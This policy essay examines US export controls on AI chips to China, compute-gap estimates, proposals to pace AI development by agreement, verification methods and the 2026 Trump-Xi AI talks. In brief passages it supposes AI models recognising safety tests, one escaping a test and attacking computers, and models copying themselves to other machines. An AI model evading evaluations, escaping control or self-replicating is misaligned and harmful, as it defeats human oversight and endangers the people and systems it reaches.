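The limit for rented compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about 19 months to do the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The rule therefore allows Chinese companies to rent enough compute for small projects, but not enough to train a competitive frontier model in a reasonable time.

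Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot split a training run among several linked sites to stay under the limit. It might still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites to run finished models for customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products and videos. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

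The rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide and restricted exports of some model weights. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

The controls still have large gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from trade records. Taiwan records its exports by where it ships them, while China records its imports by where they were made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures, which show 75 times as much of this server trade as Taiwan's do.

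Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for some of this difference. But servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in public trade figures at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

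The November rule has already changed behaviour. According to reports, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, banks paused loans for related projects, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

### How far could controls widen the gap?

On December 2, Rhodium Group published estimates for two possible American policies. The estimates are ratios of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

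| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: Washington enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks either policy requires stopping smuggling and unregulated rentals. Otherwise, Chinese firms would have no reason to use the approved route, and strict controls would not be strict in practice.

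The estimates depend heavily on how fast Chinese production grows. By 2030, the gap under strict controls would be more than three times as large as under the transactional policy if production grew slowly, but only about 1.7 times as large if it grew quickly. If strict controls caused the faster growth, the fair comparison would be strict controls with fast growth against the transactional policy with slow growth, and the gap is fivefold in both cases.

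On these figures, strict controls always leave the United States with at least as large a compute lead over China in 2030 as the transactional policy does. But strict controls give up sales to China. The figures also stop in 2030, so they don't count what a chip industry that China had built by then would go on to produce.

More efficient methods can make up for less compute, so a 12-fold compute gap does not mean a 12-fold lead in capability. If methods become three times more efficient each year, doubling the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold adds nearly eight months to the time China needs to catch up. But the same calculation overestimated Kimi K2.5's delay about fourfold. If it is off by as much again, strict controls would add only about two months to the American lead. That would still be valuable to a country with a three-month lead, and the United States could use the extra time to work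 on safety.

According to Rhodium Group, the main disagreement behind the policy debate is over the effect of full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think it may come soon and give the leader a lasting advantage. In that case, having a large gap in 2027 matters most. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects AI to develop more gradually and wants to keep China dependent on American chips. If he is right about the speed, the size of the gap in 2030 and later matters more, and by then Chinese factories could have undone much of the controls' effect.

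Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a mixture of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree. China showed in 2025 how it could retaliate, when it restricted exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need for magnets. A half-enforced policy could give Beijing a reason to build its own chips without keeping many American chips out of China.

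### Do controls make China stronger?

Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants to combine narrower controls with more investment in American innovation. One concern is that Chinese companies learn to do without American chips when they can't get enough of them.

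Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this. They counted "forks", the copies developers make of a public software project in order to change it, around the dates of major American policy decisions. For projects related to language models, Chinese developers made 0.143 more forks per project per week, or about one extra every seven weeks, while American developers made 0.012 more, or about one extra every year and a half. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited compute.

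They also found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more work into methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of a model for a new task. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with those controls.

This evidence fits the theory but does not prove that the controls caused the change. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks after the controls, and made developers everywhere far more interested in language models. China's government had also promoted open-source software for years. Jin and colleagues describe the results as "consistent with" a response to the controls.

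China apparently wants its own chip industry whether or not the United States sells to it. Chinese five-year plans made technological self-reliance a national priority before 2022, and in 2025 officials told companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell them. Export controls make that goal more urgent, and they guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But selling China more chips would probably not persuade it to keep depending on American suppliers.

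Efficient open models help the United States too, because American developers can study and copy them. Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies work with Chinese models, although American patents almost never mention them. Such borrowing makes it harder for either country to gain a lasting lead from better methods. But if controls did push Chinese companies towards open models, they slowed a rival in a way that could make dangerous AI harder to contain, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

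### Trading chips for a slower pace

The United States could also use controls as a bargaining tool. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that it threaten "throttling", meaning measures that hold back China's AI, and offer relief if both countries agree to pace their AI development. Their 2025 article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had already argued that China's progress made cooperation more sensible than racing, and the newer article adds a way to give China a reason to make a deal.

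They argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and an equal speed limit would do so even though it sounds fair. If both countries halved their speed, China would stay just as far behind in capability, and its lag would grow from three months to six.

Throttling lowers China's chance of catching up if it refuses a deal. Suppose Chinese leaders think they have a 40% chance if the race continues as it is, and strict controls would cut that to 10%. A deal that removed the controls and left China a 25% chance would be worse for it than the present race but better than a throttled one. China would also gain from the deal if slower progress made a disaster less likely. But a deal that offered no chance of catching up would still look bad to leaders who cared mainly about first place, so the United States would have to offer a real concession as well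 as threaten controls.

Americans who want restraint without giving up any lead may not get it by agreement, because China has little reason to sign. One concession the United States could offer is a common ceiling on capability instead of a common speed limit. American companies would reach the ceiling first and wait there, and China would catch up within months. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep most of its lead in compute, which would let it move ahead quickly if the agreement collapsed. Both sides could raise the ceiling as safety research improved.

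Rented compute would be a safer form of relief for Washington to offer than H200 sales. The United States cannot take back a chip it has sold, but it can cut off rented compute within hours. An American cloud company could also see how much compute each Chinese customer used. Beijing might reject the offer because China's AI industry would then depend on a supplier that could monitor its use and cut it off at any moment.

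Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States relaxes export controls and China promises stronger safety measures, and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Such a trade would be especially risky if China received the chips immediately and nobody could verify its safety promises. Goldstein and Salib ask for pacing in return. Pacing is easier to verify than safety in general, but the objection still applies if China can secretly continue at its old speed.

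Throttling could also speed up China's chip production, which would weaken the threat within a few years, and Chinese leaders may see it as an attempt to keep their country down. The best time to make an offer is probably around 2027, when Rhodium Group estimates that China will still badly need American chips.

### What each side would have to check

Good verification could be enough to stop a race if each country prefers restraint when the other is restrained too (a stag hunt). If each country prefers to race whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma), the agreement also needs penalties for cheating. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys verification methods, including some that a country can use alone and others that need its rival's cooperation. The table shows how these might apply to a pacing agreement.

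| What a country needs to know | How it could find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rival have large data centres that it has not declared? | Satellites, electricity use, records of chip production and sales | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| Is a declared data centre training a forbidden model? | Inspectors, devices attached to the chips, records of training runs | Protecting commercial and military secrets |
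| Is a new model safe enough to release? | Tests that both countries run | Models can recognise tests |
| Are AI systems secretly speeding up research? | Interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers | The work may need few chips and leave little trace |
| Has the United States lifted its controls? | Licences and deliveries | Washington can reverse them overnight |

Large data centres are the easiest to find. Suppose an agreement banned training runs as large as xAI's for Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To finish a run that size in six months, with chips running at 40% of their top speed, a country would need about 80,000 H100 chips and roughly 110 megawatts of power. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites for long.

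But the same limit becomes harder to enforce each year. If methods become three times more efficient annually, a developer could match that model with about 27,000 chips a year later. After two years it would need about 9,000 chips and 12 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply. The countries would have to lower the limit regularly or inspect an impractical number of buildings.

Smuggling makes the starting point uncertain too. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues believe reached China could supply about 13 sites of the size needed for the Grok 4 run. Trade records suggested that the chips had arrived but did not show where they all were. Americans would find China's own production even harder to count, and Chinese inspectors would have many more chips to count in the United States.

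Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check declared data centres in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots. The countries would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Inspectors could learn that a training run followed the rules without taking the finished model away.

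*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is cautiously positive about verification. It describes six largely independent kinds of checks, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. A country that cheated would have to fool several of them at once. But engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technical parts, so an agreement signed today would have to rely more on people than the paper proposes.

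Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could check what came out without learning everything that happened inside. AI is harder to inspect this way because a developer can send a finished model over a cable or carry it out on a few storage drives, so inspectors would have to watch the chips instead.

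In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from far away. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. An early AI agreement could likewise limit only the largest training runs and leave out smaller experiments. This would slow frontier AI less than a limit on all research, but each side could have some confidence that the other was complying.

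### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. But Stan notes that the presidents signed nothing on AI.

Before their next meeting, Center for American Progress proposed five goals:

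1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control.
5. A joint statement by the presidents on the risk of losing control and the possibility of pacing.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue about the "risks and benefits" of AI, which was to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each country would have to tell the other. The agreement met the first goal in outline and the third in part, because the two countries would talk regularly but had not said they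 would discuss pacing.

The missing definition could make the channel much less useful. If one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked computers in China, the US government would have to decide quickly whether to report it as a serious incident or keep it secret to avoid embarrassment. China would face the same choice if one of its models escaped. Each government might prefer to stay silent unless the rules clearly required a call.

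The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, days after the Commerce Department issued its chip rule. The talks covered minimum guardrails for AI and human involvement in military decisions. In 2024, the two countries agreed that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls that agreement sensible but a poor model for safety rules that would restrict China's AI development. Neither country gives up anything it wants by keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but pacing would require both to give up some progress.

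Trump opposes global rules for AI. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump could still make a deal with China alone and present it as his own achievement. American voters might accept one. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. But the question did not mention China, and many people who dislike the speed of AI might dislike a deal with Beijing more.

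Xi has supported international cooperation. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created, he called for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to mean this, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Party probably worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one releasing a model too early. But Xi's statement does not commit China to a slower pace, and Chinese leaders also want influence over any international rules.

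The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV posted two principles for the September talks: they had to distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition, and American rules had to apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already largely meets the second, because it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open-weight models. Yet the administration has kept its framework for testing models secret, so Chinese officials cannot see what American companies have to do. Publishing it would be an easy way to make an American offer more believable.

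Past arms control gives some reason for patience. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis. Within nine months, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and the test ban. Chinese leaders have had no similar experience with AI. Encouragingly, Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline in September before any such crisis, but neither has yet accepted a limit on what it can build.

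### Can they make the race safer without slowing it?

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for cooperation that requires neither trust nor a slower pace. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. But both countries would suffer if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through software and supply chains used worldwide, so both have a reason to help contain it.

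Governments can realistically start here before they have solved the problem of verification. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy similarly suggests sharing information about risks and ways to measure them without expecting an agreement at first. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. Scientists in the two countries therefore already have useful results to compare.

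Some of the benefits would come even if only one country cooperated. The Center for American Progress points out that if American researchers published better ways to control AI, Chinese companies could build them into their open-weight models, making those models safer for everyone who uses them. The US would have to separate this research from methods that make AI more capable, but the two often overlap. For example, a technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

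Zhang and Du's pessimism about slowing down is less convincing as a general rule. Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous weapons before, and even on its own the United States could delay slightly without losing its lead. They are probably right about the near future, since Trump and Bessent oppose a pause and the methods for verifying one are incomplete. But cooperation on incidents mostly helps after something has gone wrong. It would not give researchers the extra time they need if AI is improving faster than they can learn to control it.

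Safety cooperation can also prepare for a later slowdown. If American and Chinese scientists agreed on a test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, for example, their governments could agree to stop training any model that can. The scientists could develop such a test now without either country slowing down.
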